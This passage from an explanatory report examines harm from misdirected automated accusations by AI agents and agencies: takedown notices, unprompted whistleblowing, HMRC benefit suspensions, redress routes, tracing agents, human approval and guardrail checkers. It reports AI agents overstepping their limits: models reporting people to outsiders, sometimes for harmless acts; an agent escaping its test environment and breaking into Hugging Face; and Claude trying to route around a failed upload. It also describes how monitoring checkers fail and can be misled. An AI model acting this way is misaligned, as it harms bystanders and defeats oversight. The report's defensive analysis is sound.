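The wrongdoing in that scenario was real within the simulation, so the report was not a false accusation. But Anthropic warned that such behaviour could misfire if an agent saw incomplete or misleading information. An agent with access to one company mailbox has little context for the messages, so it may find a spreadsheet with altered figures without knowing that somebody explained the correction in a meeting.

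Later tests showed that models could report people for harmless acts. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to stage scenarios for another, and tried it on 14 models. The models reported wrongdoing more often when they had more freedom to act and when the organisation's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing. In some scenarios the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea, but in several cases models still tried to report it. Anthropic suggested that they were responding to story elements such as secret documents and worried employees more than to any actual harm.

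A real office produces many documents that look suspicious to someone who does not know the business, and most of them have an innocent explanation. An agent that reacts to whatever looks like a typical scandal will make the same kind of error as a copyright system that flags a NASA mission because it shares a model's name.

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) staged misconduct in a range of simulated workplaces and found that reporting rates varied widely between model families. Telling an agent to act morally raised the rate substantially, while a more complex task, more tools or a detailed workflow lowered it. An agent with a long list of invoices to process is therefore less likely to write to the police than one told to look through the files and do what is right. Operators control much of this through their instructions, although few would expect an appeal to ethics to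 lead an agent to report their own staff.

All of these tests were simulations, and the companies have since replaced the models involved. The results show which conditions encourage an agent to report somebody, but not how often today's agents would do it. Developers can also change the behaviour directly. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asked the model to basically rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now. It explained that the model's judgment was not yet good enough, that mistakes could do great harm, and that society had no arrangements for handling such reports. Training does not guarantee that the model will comply, but the policy is a marked change from treating the behaviour as a side effect to warn users about.

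### Acting first and asking later

People can safely ignore a stray sales email, but if they ignore an accusation, the authority may take their silence as an admission. MiDAS did so after ten days, and HMRC ended the benefit of people who did not answer. The accused has to respond by the accuser's deadline, even when the accusation is absurd.

A false accusation is hard to answer because the accused often has to prove that something did not happen. HMRC asked families for tickets and booking confirmations showing when they left and re-entered the country. A family that never boarded its flight has no return ticket, but it can offer bank statements, a letter from the school and medical records, which take time to collect and reveal private matters to a stranger. This will be easier for people with well-kept records and a helpful employer than for people who are ill, are self-employed or have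 recently moved.

The authority usually has reasons to act before it hears from the person accused. A bank that waits may lose the money, and police who telephone a suspect first may lose the evidence. HMRC had a weaker reason for suspending child benefit. It argued in an internal document that stopping payments would protect public funds and prompt claimants to get in touch, as The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* revealed.

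By a rough calculation, HMRC gained little by stopping payments before giving claimants time to reply. At 2026 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, or about £195 a month. If HMRC had given everyone a month to reply first, and all 9,300 ineligible claimants had two children, it would have paid them about £1.8 million more, some of which it could have recovered later. To avoid that cost, it stopped the payments of 14,400 eligible families, saving about £125 for each family it wrongly cut off. HMRC paid the money back, but many parents spent weeks without it, and some reported serious distress.

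Since March 2026 HMRC has given people that month to reply. By late July it had closed about 650 of the new cases and found just over half of the claimants still entitled to the benefit, so the checks had become only somewhat more accurate. But a false accusation does much less harm when the authority asks first, because an eligible family that replies in time spends an afternoon on paperwork instead of losing the benefit.

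Compensation has covered very little of the harm. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 to 51 claimants, about £63 each. HMRC told the National Audit Office that compensation and complaints had stayed low. Michigan's experience suggests that such figures can greatly understate the harm, because most people there did not contest a false finding of fraud. A parent who has just got a benefit back may also have little energy to claim for the stress of losing it.

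### What missed fraud and abuse cost

Governments that do not look for fraud lose a lot of money. *Fraud costing taxpayers up to £81BILLION a year* (O'Donnell, 2026) reports an estimate by the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that fraud and error cost the public between £55 billion and £81 billion a year. The committee criticised ministers for using too little AI and data analysis. In the benefits system alone, overpayments came to £9.5 billion in 2024–25, or 3.3% of spending. *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown* (Dunton, 2026) attributes some of this to mistakes by officials, and better checks on claimants would not recover that part.

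Enforcement may be reducing benefit fraud. The government told Parliament in September 2026 that the rate was 2.2%, down from a peak of 3.0% in 2021–22, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The government listed several measures, including extra staff, case reviews and prosecutions, so the fall is weak evidence of what automated checks in particular achieve.

The case for HMRC's travel checks on child benefit claims is stronger than their reputation suggests. HMRC estimates that it loses about £270 million a year to fraud and error in child benefit, mostly because people do not report changes in their circumstances. After registering a newborn, a family may not hear from HMRC again until the child is 16. The first large round of travel checks saved an estimated £60 million despite its mistakes. The obvious alternative, regularly asking every family to prove its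 eligibility, would burden 6.9 million households to find the small share who should not be paid. The National Audit Office criticised HMRC severely but urged it to keep trying new methods.

HMRC did not need to suspend payments first or skip the employment check to make these savings. The savings came from identifying people who had moved away, which the pilot had done while sparing claimants who clearly had a job in Britain. Its 14-to-1 estimate of savings to costs also left out any losses to eligible families.

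Missed child abuse is harder to weigh against wrongful reports than missed fraud is, because a refund cannot make up for it. The German detectives' union BDK says that a considerable share of investigations into child abuse images begins with tips from internet companies' detection systems, mostly about material exchanged in private messages, email and cloud storage. Nobody else is likely to report this material, since the people exchanging it want to keep it secret and the children usually cannot complain. If companies reported only when they were certain, some children would remain with their abusers.

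For that reason, a reporting system should probably tolerate more false alarms about abuse than about unpaid fees or copied photographs. But Heise reports that officers at Germany's federal police are already overwhelmed by the volume of tips, and the 99,000 that described no crime under German law took time away from the other 106,000.

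## Can the person harmed find out who sent it and have it undone?

HMRC wrote to every family whose child benefit it suspended, so those families at least knew what had happened and whom to reply to. Someone harmed by an AI agent's mistake may know neither. To get the mistake corrected, they have to notice it, find out who is responsible and work out who can reverse it.

### Noticing that something has happened

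The owner of Northlight Lamp Co. would probably hear about the complaint from the marketplace. But a host's duty to notify its users doesn't cover every removal. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, a host that removes material because the host itself spotted apparent infringement can keep its safe harbor without telling the user.

Bystanders have less information to act on when no takedown law applies. Suppose an AI agent rearranging one customer's trip cancels another passenger's seat. That passenger sees that the booking is gone and has no reason to suspect an AI agent.

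The 2026 study *When Agents Act Unwatched* looked for ways in which such a person could respond. It covered 63 public documents about agent systems: 46 research papers and 17 other items, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. One researcher recorded how clearly each document described certain functions and effects:

| | Clear | Partial | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
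| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Records of what it did | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 |
| A pause before consequential actions | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| A way to undo or repair an action | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Only one document set out a clear way to bring a challenge, and it was about designing AI systems in general, not about a working agent. A feedback form did not count unless the document also explained who would review the complaint.

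These figures do not show how many agents lack a complaints procedure. The documents in the study were chosen for their technical detail, no second researcher checked the coding, and companies may have procedures they do not publish. There is also little reason for a research paper about an agent's abilities to describe a complaints procedure. But a bystander can only use a procedure they can find. The study recommends giving each consequential action an identifier that the affected person can quote to the organisation responsible, without needing access to the agent's full records.

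### Why the sender is hard to identify

A takedown notice must include contact details, so the lamp seller may be able to write to whoever complained. The contact may be an enforcement firm or agent service rather than the shop, but it gives her somewhere to start. An email or blog post may reveal much less about who sent it. An agent's account shows whatever name its operator chose, which is how the operator behind the attack on the matplotlib maintainer stayed anonymous. The agent's server may belong to a cloud company with thousands of other customers. If the agent reveals which model it runs on, that only narrows the search to the model's users.

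Chocron and colleagues say the sender is hard to trace because the evidence is divided. The recipient can see what the agent did but not which account paid for the model. The company that hosts the model has records of that account but cannot easily tell which of its sessions produced a particular email. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its own test. They learned where the attack came from only when the two investigations connected, although both companies had far more technical expertise than an ordinary bystander.

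Intermediaries may also withhold the sender's name. Complaints to Google often appear in the Lumen archive without it. *Frivolous Google copyright claims ‘censor’ Investigate Europe gambling exposé* (Peigné, 2025) reports that Google generally tells only law enforcement who sent frivolous claims. American copyright law lets a copyright owner ask the clerk of a federal court for a subpoena to identify the person who posted allegedly infringing material, but it offers no equivalent shortcut to someone who wants to identify a false accuser.

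### Tracing an agent through its model

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to match an agent's messages to the records of the company hosting its model. Suppose an agent keeps emailing a charity about an invoice the charity does not owe. The charity's email provider could reply with a made-up reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19, and note the time. When the agent reads the reply, it sends the text to its model, so the code appears in the hosting company's records. The provider then asks each of the main model companies to search its records from around that time for the code. The company that finds it can identify the account and warn the operator or suspend the agent.

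A code can get lost before it reaches the model, because a telephone agent may mishear it and other agents summarise a page before passing it on. For these cases, the paper proposes planting a combination of broader features, such as an angry tone, a particular topic and a habit of speech. Each is common, but few sessions in a short period will contain all of them. The company looks for sessions with at least *m* of the *k* planted features.

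The researchers tested this on computer-generated conversations, stored web pages and purpose-built hacking exercises. With five features planted, the results were:

| Setting | Features required for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

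In a search covering 10,000 conversations, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 wrong matches. When nine features were planted and six were required for a match, the rate fell to 0.20%, or about 20 wrong matches, but the search found only 79% of the marked conversations. A person would still have to review the list before anyone acted on it, to avoid accusing bystanders.

Exact codes are much better suited to honest mistakes. The search recovered every code it looked for in the conversations and hacking exercises. An operator who has made a mistake has no reason to filter codes out, while an operator who wants to hide can rewrite or discard incoming text, though this tends to damage the agent's work.

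The method's main weakness for bystanders is that it requires the agent to read something new. An agent that files one mistaken complaint and moves on will never see the code. The wording of the complaint might be used to trace the agent instead, since the model company also records what its model writes. However, Chocron and colleagues tested only marks planted in what an agent reads.

The method also depends on model companies keeping records and agreeing to search them, and it cannot trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own computers. Under the paper's proposal, only authorised bodies, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, could request a search. They could get the agent stopped without telling the bystander whose it was. Nobody has yet tried the method on agents in ordinary use.

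### The counter-notice

The lamp seller can contest the removal of her listings without identifying the shop, because the marketplace will pass her reply to whoever complained. Her counter-notice must include:

- her signature
- the material removed and where it appeared
- a statement, under penalty of perjury, that she believes in good faith that the removal resulted from a mistake or misidentification
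- her name, address and telephone number
- her consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court and her agreement to accept legal papers from the complainant.

She swears that she believes the removal was a mistake, whereas the shop swears only that it has authority to act for the copyright owner.

If she works from home, she also has to give a stranger her home address. GitHub removes personal details from the counter-notices it publishes, but its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* warns that GitHub may give affected parties the full version. People worried about their privacy can pay a lawyer to file for them. GitHub also advises users to investigate the claim and probably consult a lawyer before they reply, since the complainant may sue. Someone living abroad also has to agree to an American court's jurisdiction, which is a serious step to take over a few photographs.

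After receiving a valid counter-notice, the host must restore the material in 10 to 14 business days, or about two to three weeks, unless the complainant informs it of a lawsuit. The wait gives a copyright owner time to sue, but it is just as long when the complainant named the wrong shop and has no intention of suing. The seller could get her listings back sooner by persuading the complainant to withdraw the complaint, if she can reach a person there who reads the messages.

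The counter-notice covers only the removed material. Section 512 sets no deadline for reopening her suspended account, so reopening it depends on the marketplace's own terms. The procedure also doesn't cover complaints about trademarks or fraud, so itch.io could not have used it to get its domain back after BrandShield reported the site for "fraud and phishing".

### Disappearing from search results

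A search engine does not host the pages it lists and often has no relationship with their owners. Google says it frequently cannot notify a site's owner about a copyright complaint because it doesn't know who the owner is or how to reach them. It does alert owners who have registered with Search Console, its free service for websites. A delisted page stays online, so an owner who visits it will see nothing wrong.

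Google takes about six hours on average to process a removal request sent through its web form. It also accepts complaints about pages it has not yet indexed, to keep them out of future search results. The owner of an established page may notice a loss of visitors, but if a page never appeared in the results, there is no drop in search traffic for its owner to notice.

In 2026, Google removed two Press Gazette articles from its search results after copyright complaints. Both were about Clickout Media, a company that Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, had accused of exploiting the reputations of news sites to promote online casinos. *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results* (Ponsford, 2026) reported the first removal in March. The complaint was that Press Gazette had copied an unrelated article from The Verge, according to Techdirt's *Someone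 Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story*. The second removal followed a claim in June, from a sender calling itself DRF Corp, that the other article had copied a forum post about casinos, according to *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search* (Ponsford, 2026).

Both complaints look like abuse, though nobody has publicly identified the people behind them. Google did not notify Press Gazette of either removal, according to Waugh (2026), in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*. Search specialists following the story spotted the removals and told the publication. The target of an honest mistake would not be notified either.

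Press Gazette got its articles back quickly. PPC Land's *Google reinstates articles exposing Clickout Media after bogus DMCA takedowns* reports that Google reversed the March removal in under 48 hours. The June article had returned by 2 July. Both times, Press Gazette had publicised the removal and asked Google for comment. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s DMCA Removal System Is Being Exploited To Erase Real Pages* notes that most sites cannot attract attention this way.

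Pedro Dias, a former Google search specialist, expects other owners to fare much worse. In a post reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, Dias estimates that getting a page back takes at least two weeks, and at least a couple of months if several complaints target it. Dias also thinks owners who rely on Search Console alone will miss about 80% of complaints when there are many. Dias gave no data and was campaigning for Google to change its system, so these are rough estimates.

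A site owner who objects is also in a weaker position than a user of a hosting service, because Google says only that it "may" reinstate the link after a counter-notice.

### Reasons and appeals in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users more information and more ways to object. A host that removes a user's material or suspends an account must tell the user the facts and the legal or contractual grounds for its decision. It must also disclose whether it used automated means and, where relevant, whether it acted on a complaint. It must name the complainant only where this is strictly necessary, so a lamp seller in Lisbon would learn why she had lost her shop but might not learn who had complained.

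She would then have at least six months to challenge both the account suspension and the removal of the nine listings through the marketplace's free internal complaints system. The marketplace could not leave the decision entirely to software, and she would not have to accept the jurisdiction of an American court. She could also go to an independent dispute settlement body certified by a national regulator, though its decision would not bind the marketplace. Small platforms generally do not have to offer either route.

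The Act does less for owners of delisted pages, because its duty to give reasons applies to hosting services and their users. *After Google Europe Delisting Notice* (Cox, 2026) describes a notice that Google sent to the news site Talk of the Sound in August. Google did not identify the affected pages or the requester, or explain its decision. Cox searched Google from Ireland for two people's names, then for headlines and distinctive phrases from the site's reporting, and compared the results to infer what Google had removed. A publisher can hardly argue for restoring a page without knowing which page Google delisted.

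If an agent wrongly reported someone to an employer, neither the American counter-notice nor these European appeals would help that person, because no platform would have removed anything of theirs.

### Why corrections do not travel

Suppose the lamp seller gets all nine listings back, and the next week the shop's agent searches the marketplace again and finds the photographs it complained about. If nobody has told it about the mistake, it may treat them as reposted by the copier and send a new complaint. A counter-notice resolves only one complaint, and nothing in the procedure stops the same sender or another one from filing a new complaint about the same listings.

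Peigné reports that unknown senders filed more than 50 complaints against coverage of an online casino investigation by Investigate Europe, a group of investigative journalists. The complaints appear to have been deliberately false. Media partners in several countries got their articles restored, but new complaints followed. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) notes that senders can automate complaints in bulk, while the people accused usually have to answer one at a time. An agent that repeats an honest mistake creates the same imbalance.

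If the agent has sent the same accusation to five intermediaries, the seller needs all five to correct the error. Even if she had an 80% chance with each, and their decisions were independent, her chance of persuading all five would be only about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Itch.io persuaded its host but not its registrar, and its site went offline.

Copies of the accusation may remain after it is corrected. *When Agents Act Unwatched* similarly notes that restoring a file does not retract a version that others have already downloaded, and that cancelling an agent's action does not delete data it has copied. A customer who finds the complaint against the lamp seller in a public archive such as Lumen may not realise that it was wrong, even though Lumen warns that its records do not prove a claim was valid.

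### The case for fast removal

Platforms have good reason not to make every complainant wait. Dominic Young, a publishing executive quoted by Waugh, notes that both the platform and whoever posts infringing material can profit from it until the owner complains. In a statement also quoted by Waugh, Google said that it wanted to make reporting easy and efficient for rights holders while protecting access to information and fighting fraud, and that the vast majority of its copyright removals came from senders with a record of valid complaints. Google rejects some obvious errors, such as a film studio's request to remove an official trailer.

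Suppose a host receives 100 complaints, five of which are wrong, and waits a week before acting. The 95 genuine complainants would together face 95 extra weeks of copying. If all five innocent users objected in time, they would avoid at least two weeks of removal each, or ten weeks in total. The delay would be worthwhile only if a week of wrongful removal did at least 9.5 times as much harm as a week of copying. That may be true for a shop that loses all its income, but probably not for most removals. The benefit would also shrink if many innocent users never replied, as YouTube's low dispute rate and Michigan's unused appeals suggest.

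This argument supports removing material quickly after a complaint, but not restoring it slowly. A host could remove material just as quickly and still restore it after two days when the complainant has plainly named the wrong business. Under current American rules, a host that restored material before the ten business days were up could lose its protection against the complainant, so Congress would have to change the timetable.

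Intermediaries can also take more care with complaints that are harder to judge. When someone claims that software breaks a technical lock on copyrighted material, GitHub has legal and technical experts review the claim and tries to contact the developer before disabling anything. If it cannot tell whether the claim is valid, it leaves the software online. If it processes a takedown, it offers the developer a free referral to an independent lawyer. Handling every complaint this way would be very expensive for a company that receives millions of them, but limiting the extra checks to cases where a mistake could close someone's business would cost much less.

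## Which precautions stop a misdirected message before it does harm?

The owner of Northlight Lamp Co. would have lost nothing if someone had compared her listings with the photographs she supposedly copied. The lamp shop that accused her could have done this before complaining, and the marketplace could have done it before acting. The developer could have built the agent to make the comparison itself.

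### Checks an operator can automate

The shop's agent found the right page and then entered the wrong account. An ordinary program could prevent this by copying the seller's account number from the offending page into the form, so the agent never has to look up a trading name.

Where no such number exists, a program can check the address against a second source. Before an agent emails a charity, for example, the program can check that the address appears on the charity's own website. This check would have caught the addresses that AI Village's agents made up.

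The best evidence for checking a second source is HMRC's belated check of employment records, which revealed many errors because those records have different faults from flight records. Checking a phone number on a second website would not help if that site had copied the same outdated number from the first.

A program can also open each page and confirm that the disputed material is there. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of course slides, recommends rechecking the conditions for an action at the moment of execution, because they may have changed since approval. The program would also need an up-to-date list of licences to tell whether a seller has permission to use a photograph.

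Sending a small batch first can reveal a fault that affects many messages. Suppose 10% of the complaints sent by a shop's agent name the wrong seller. A batch of 50 will almost certainly contain at least one such complaint. But if only one wrongly accused seller in ten objects, the shop has a 40% chance of hearing from any of them. Someone therefore has to inspect the batch instead of waiting for objections. Later samples need inspection too, since an agent can start accurately and get worse, as AI Village's did.

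A volume cap limits how much damage an agent can do before anyone notices a fault. If 2% of complaints are wrong and the shop takes three days to find out, an agent limited to 100 complaints a day will have wrongly accused six people, while one that sends 10,000 on the first day will have wrongly accused 200. The cap doesn't make the complaints more accurate, and sending all 10,000 would take 100 days. That delay would hardly matter to a small shop, but it would badly hamper a firm fighting large-scale piracy.

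Finally, a person has to answer replies. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh left the agent to handle objections to its own conduct. A named person who can withdraw a complaint and add the seller to a list of people not to accuse again can prevent a repeat of the mistake, though not the first one.

### What human approval costs

A person who reads every message before it is sent could catch errors that automated checks miss. But at 30 seconds each, 10,000 messages take about 83 hours to read, or two weeks of full-time work. If the reader costs $30 an hour, the operator pays $2,500 to approve messages that its agent sends for $500. An operator who bought an agent to save staff time has little reason to pay for this review.

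Much of that reading would go to messages that can hardly hurt a stranger, such as delivery dates for existing customers. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends concentrating human attention on actions that are consequential, hard to reverse or uncertain, or that affect people other than the user. Accusations and first contacts fit this description well. Suppose the 10,000 messages include 300 accusations and 700 first contacts that accuse nobody:

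| What the person reads | Messages | Hours | Cost at $30 an hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything, at 30 seconds each | 10,000 | 83 | $2,500 |
| Accusations and first contacts, at 30 seconds each | 1,000 | 8 | $250 |
| The same, but with five minutes for each accusation | 1,000 | 31 | $925 |

Five minutes is enough to open the seller's page and compare the photographs, and it adds $2.50 to the cost of each complaint. If a correct takedown is worth $50, as in the earlier example, a complaint now needs about a 5% chance of being right to be worth sending, instead of 0.1%.

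The shop should have a program, not the agent, choose which messages need approval, because an agent that mistakes a stranger for the copier may also mistake an accusation for a routine enquiry. The program can recognise first contacts by checking recipients against the customer list, and it can treat every use of a complaint form as an accusation.

Approval also has to be specific. According to the UT Austin slides, an approval should cover one exact effect and "never a goal". Under that rule, the owner would approve a complaint about nine particular listings, not a plan to deal with everyone using the shop's pictures.

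### How well people catch errors

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how carefully people approve an agent's actions. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code, a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. In each session, one request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

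Anthropic's automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Adding human review would have raised this only to 89.6%, because people rejected just six of the 116 commands that the checker allowed.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. People may take more care before they accuse a real business. But the test was easier in one respect, because the danger was visible in the text, while nothing in a complaint shows that it names the wrong lamp seller.

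The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* describes a similar decline, quoting Amazon's Brandwine as saying that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job."

Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users rejected only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it proposed. Part of the gap must reflect taste, since a user can reject a sound plan. Still, the figures support having reviewers check 300 accusations carefully rather than glance at 10,000 messages. An operator can also test its reviewers by occasionally adding a draft that names the wrong business and counting how often they approve it.

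### Written rules for models

Developers can change the behaviour of every operator's agent at once. OpenAI (2025) publishes the intended behaviour of its models in the Model Spec. It lists sending emails, spending money and deleting files as side effects, which the models should keep to a minimum. Models should favour approaches that are "minimally disruptive — to the user, as well as non-users" and, where possible, easy to reverse. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may offer advice but must not message the colleague on its own initiative.

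The Model Spec also requires an agent to stay within a scope agreed with its user. The scope can limit the agent's tools, spending and time, and it must include a point at which the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope. OpenAI added these principles for agents in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The notes on later updates, the latest from August 2026, mention no change to the limits on scope and side effects.

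Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not harm or deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for. The constitution also sets a higher standard for actions nobody requested than for actions Claude is instructed to take. If the lamp shop asks for a complaint to the marketplace, these rules should discourage the agent from also writing to the seller's bank.

The rules are much less useful against the misdirected complaint itself. The shop did ask for a complaint, and the agent believes the account it has entered is the copier's, so it has no reason to think a third party is involved. A rule about care for strangers can prevent this error only if it leads the agent to check whose account it has entered.

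The agent may instead treat the account as a missing detail and fill it in itself. Under OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, models working as agents should supply missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". Asking about every detail would defeat the purpose of an agent, and according to the Model Spec, too many trivial confirmations can train users to approve everything. But an agent should not guess the identity of the person it accuses.

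Models also do not follow their rules perfectly. OpenAI acknowledged in the Model Spec that its models did not yet fully reflect it, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented tests of how well they do.

Training has to include the kind of work agents do. Anthropic attributes misbehaviour by earlier models in simulated workplaces largely to gaps in their safety training. When it trained Claude 4, the great majority of the safety examples were ordinary chats without tools, so a model that had learned to decline a harmful request in conversation had not necessarily learned what to do with access to an email account.

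### Models that check an agent's actions

A guardrail model is a second AI system that examines an agent's actions and can flag or block them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one with two stages. A fast filter blocks anything doubtful, and a slower stage reasons about the blocked actions and releases those it classifies as safe.

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted:

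| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the full system could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. For accusations, an operator might do better with the fast filter alone. If the same rates applied, it would stop about 25 of 300 sound complaints, and a person could review those in a couple of hours.

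One of Anthropic's examples closely resembles the lamp case. A user of a shared computer cluster told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic designed the checker to block such guesses.

The checker receives the user's requests and the agent's actions, but not the agent's search results. Anthropic removes those results so that hidden instructions on a web page cannot influence the checker. Without them, the checker cannot determine whether the agent found an identifier or made it up. An operator who relies on such a checker still needs a separate check of the address or account.

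*AgentDoG* instead examines the whole course of an agent's work, including what its tools returned. It looks for failures such as entering the wrong details in a suitable tool and using a tool's output without checking it. In principle, a checker with this information could notice that the account on the complaint form differs from the one on the offending page, but it would also read any hidden instructions on that page.

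OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions. Codex performed 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, a workspace that limits what it can affect. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases, so it asked the user only three times instead of 720.

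In tests, the reviewing agent rejected 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the agent does not guarantee security. When they tried to defeat it, they found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

Unclear cases seem to be much harder. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an independent test of 128 ambiguous scenarios in which Anthropic's system missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many risky changes never reached the checker because the agent made them by editing files in its own project. The test was intentionally difficult, so 81% is not a typical miss rate. But a misdirected message is probably more like these scenarios than like an obviously destructive command, because the user did ask for a complaint and only the target is wrong.

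A checker can catch more when it has more background information. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's checker with artificial attacks, Anthropic gave the checker more details about the projects it was protecting, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. For an agent that files complaints, the equivalent information would be the shop's licences, its customer list and a record of past mistakes.

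None of these tests measured messages to strangers. Anthropic nonetheless announced in October 2026 that automated checks would replace approval of each action by default in most Claude apps on three of its subscription plans. This is probably an improvement for operators who would approve everything by habit, but it could be worse for those who read every accusation carefully. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to working systems.

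### Why an instruction is weaker than a missing tool

After the email to Rob Pike, AI Village told its agents not to send unsolicited email. The agents could still send it, so the precaution depends on the models following the instruction every time. If an agent follows it 99.9% of the time and has 10,000 opportunities to write to a stranger, it will send about ten unwanted emails.

An instruction may also become less effective during a long task. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, gave small language models a safety instruction followed by varying amounts of unrelated text, then tried to trick them into answering harmful requests. The instruction helped less as the text grew longer, and eventually the models did worse than with no instruction. Small trained additions to the models kept working, but they raised the rate at which the models refused harmless requests by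 10 to 18 percentage points. The experiment did not involve unwanted emails, and larger models may follow instructions for longer, but an agent that runs for days accumulates a lot of text.

Removing the ability to send email is more reliable, provided the operator closes every route. Willison at first thought AI Village should simply have disabled the agents' email accounts, but then realised that an agent with unrestricted use of a web browser could register for a free account elsewhere. Similarly, when Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive at Anthropic, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the automated checker stopped it.

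An operator who wants a firm limit can put a separate program between the agent and the internet that allows only approved email addresses and websites. The agent can still draft a message to a stranger, but a person has to approve the recipient's address before the message can be sent. This makes the agent less useful. For example, it cannot contact a new supplier for a café without help. The operator also has to prevent the agent from editing the list of approved addresses and websites.

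### What intermediaries can screen

An intermediary receives complaints from all senders, including those who take no precautions. It can require the sender to name each target. GitHub normally requires this for forks, but an exception let Anthropic's notice take down thousands of unnamed ones. A rights owner who has to name every copy will miss some, and those copies stay online.

Naming each target would not have protected the owner of Northlight Lamp Co., because the agent named her listings exactly. The marketplace could have caught the error by asking for the original photograph with each reported listing. Image-matching software would have found no match, because she took her own pictures. A copier can crop or alter a photograph to avoid a match, so the marketplace should send unmatched complaints to a person rather than reject them.

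Human review of every complaint is impractical for a large intermediary. At five minutes each, 10,000 complaints a day would occupy more than 100 full-time reviewers. It makes more sense to review complaints that could close an account or that come from first-time or occasional senders. Several services in Urban and colleagues' study treated such senders as the main warning sign. But a photographer with one stolen picture then waits longer than a film studio that files thousands of complaints, and whoever copied the picture keeps selling it in the meantime.

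The intermediary can also limit senders with poor records, but it needs a better measure of a sender's record than the number of objections. Suppose the marketplace checks 100 randomly chosen complaints from each large sender every month. If 5% of a sender's complaints are wrong, the sample will contain about five wrong complaints, and checking the sample will take a little over eight hours.

If that sender files 10,000 complaints a month, suspending it would spare about 500 innocent sellers but leave up 9,500 listings that really are copies until someone else reports them. The marketplace could instead lower the sender's daily limit, or require it to have a person approve each complaint until the error rate falls.

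Agent services make records harder to interpret. If one service files complaints for 500 shops under a single account, a few careless shops can spoil the record for the others. If every shop files under its own name, the marketplace sees 500 new senders with no record, even if the same faulty agent wrote all their complaints. The marketplace would need to know both the shop and the service behind each complaint to find the source of the errors.

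Some intermediaries reserve their most powerful tools for approved senders, as YouTube does with Content ID. This stops careless newcomers from sending bulk complaints, but it favours large companies over independent musicians who also have work to protect. Senders can also become less accurate after they are approved, as Topple Track did, so they still need random checks.

An intermediary can also keep a record of the removals it has reversed. After restoring the seller's listings, it could have a person review any further complaint about them before removing anything. The lamp shop's agent could then no longer close an innocent seller's shop by repeating its first mistake, though a copier who had won back a listing by lying would benefit from the same delay.

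## What does takedown law require of someone who sends an automated notice?

The owner of Northlight Lamp Co. lost her listings because another shop's agent entered the wrong account in a takedown complaint. She can sue that shop for damages under section 512(f) of US copyright law, but she must show that the shop knew its complaint was false. If nobody at the shop read the complaint before the agent filed it, the shop can truthfully say it didn't know.

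### What the sender states and swears

The sender of a takedown notice states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, but swears, under penalty of perjury, only that it is authorised to act for the copyright owner. The lamp shop owns the copied photographs, so it does not commit perjury by accusing the wrong seller. Even a deliberate lie about the infringement would not breach the perjury clause if the sender represented the owner.

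Section 512(f) covers the rest of the notice. Anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing must pay the resulting damages, including legal fees. Both the accused user and the host can claim, but only for losses caused by the host relying on the notice to remove something. Automattic therefore probably has no claim for the time its staff spent rejecting Enforcity's notices about blank pages.

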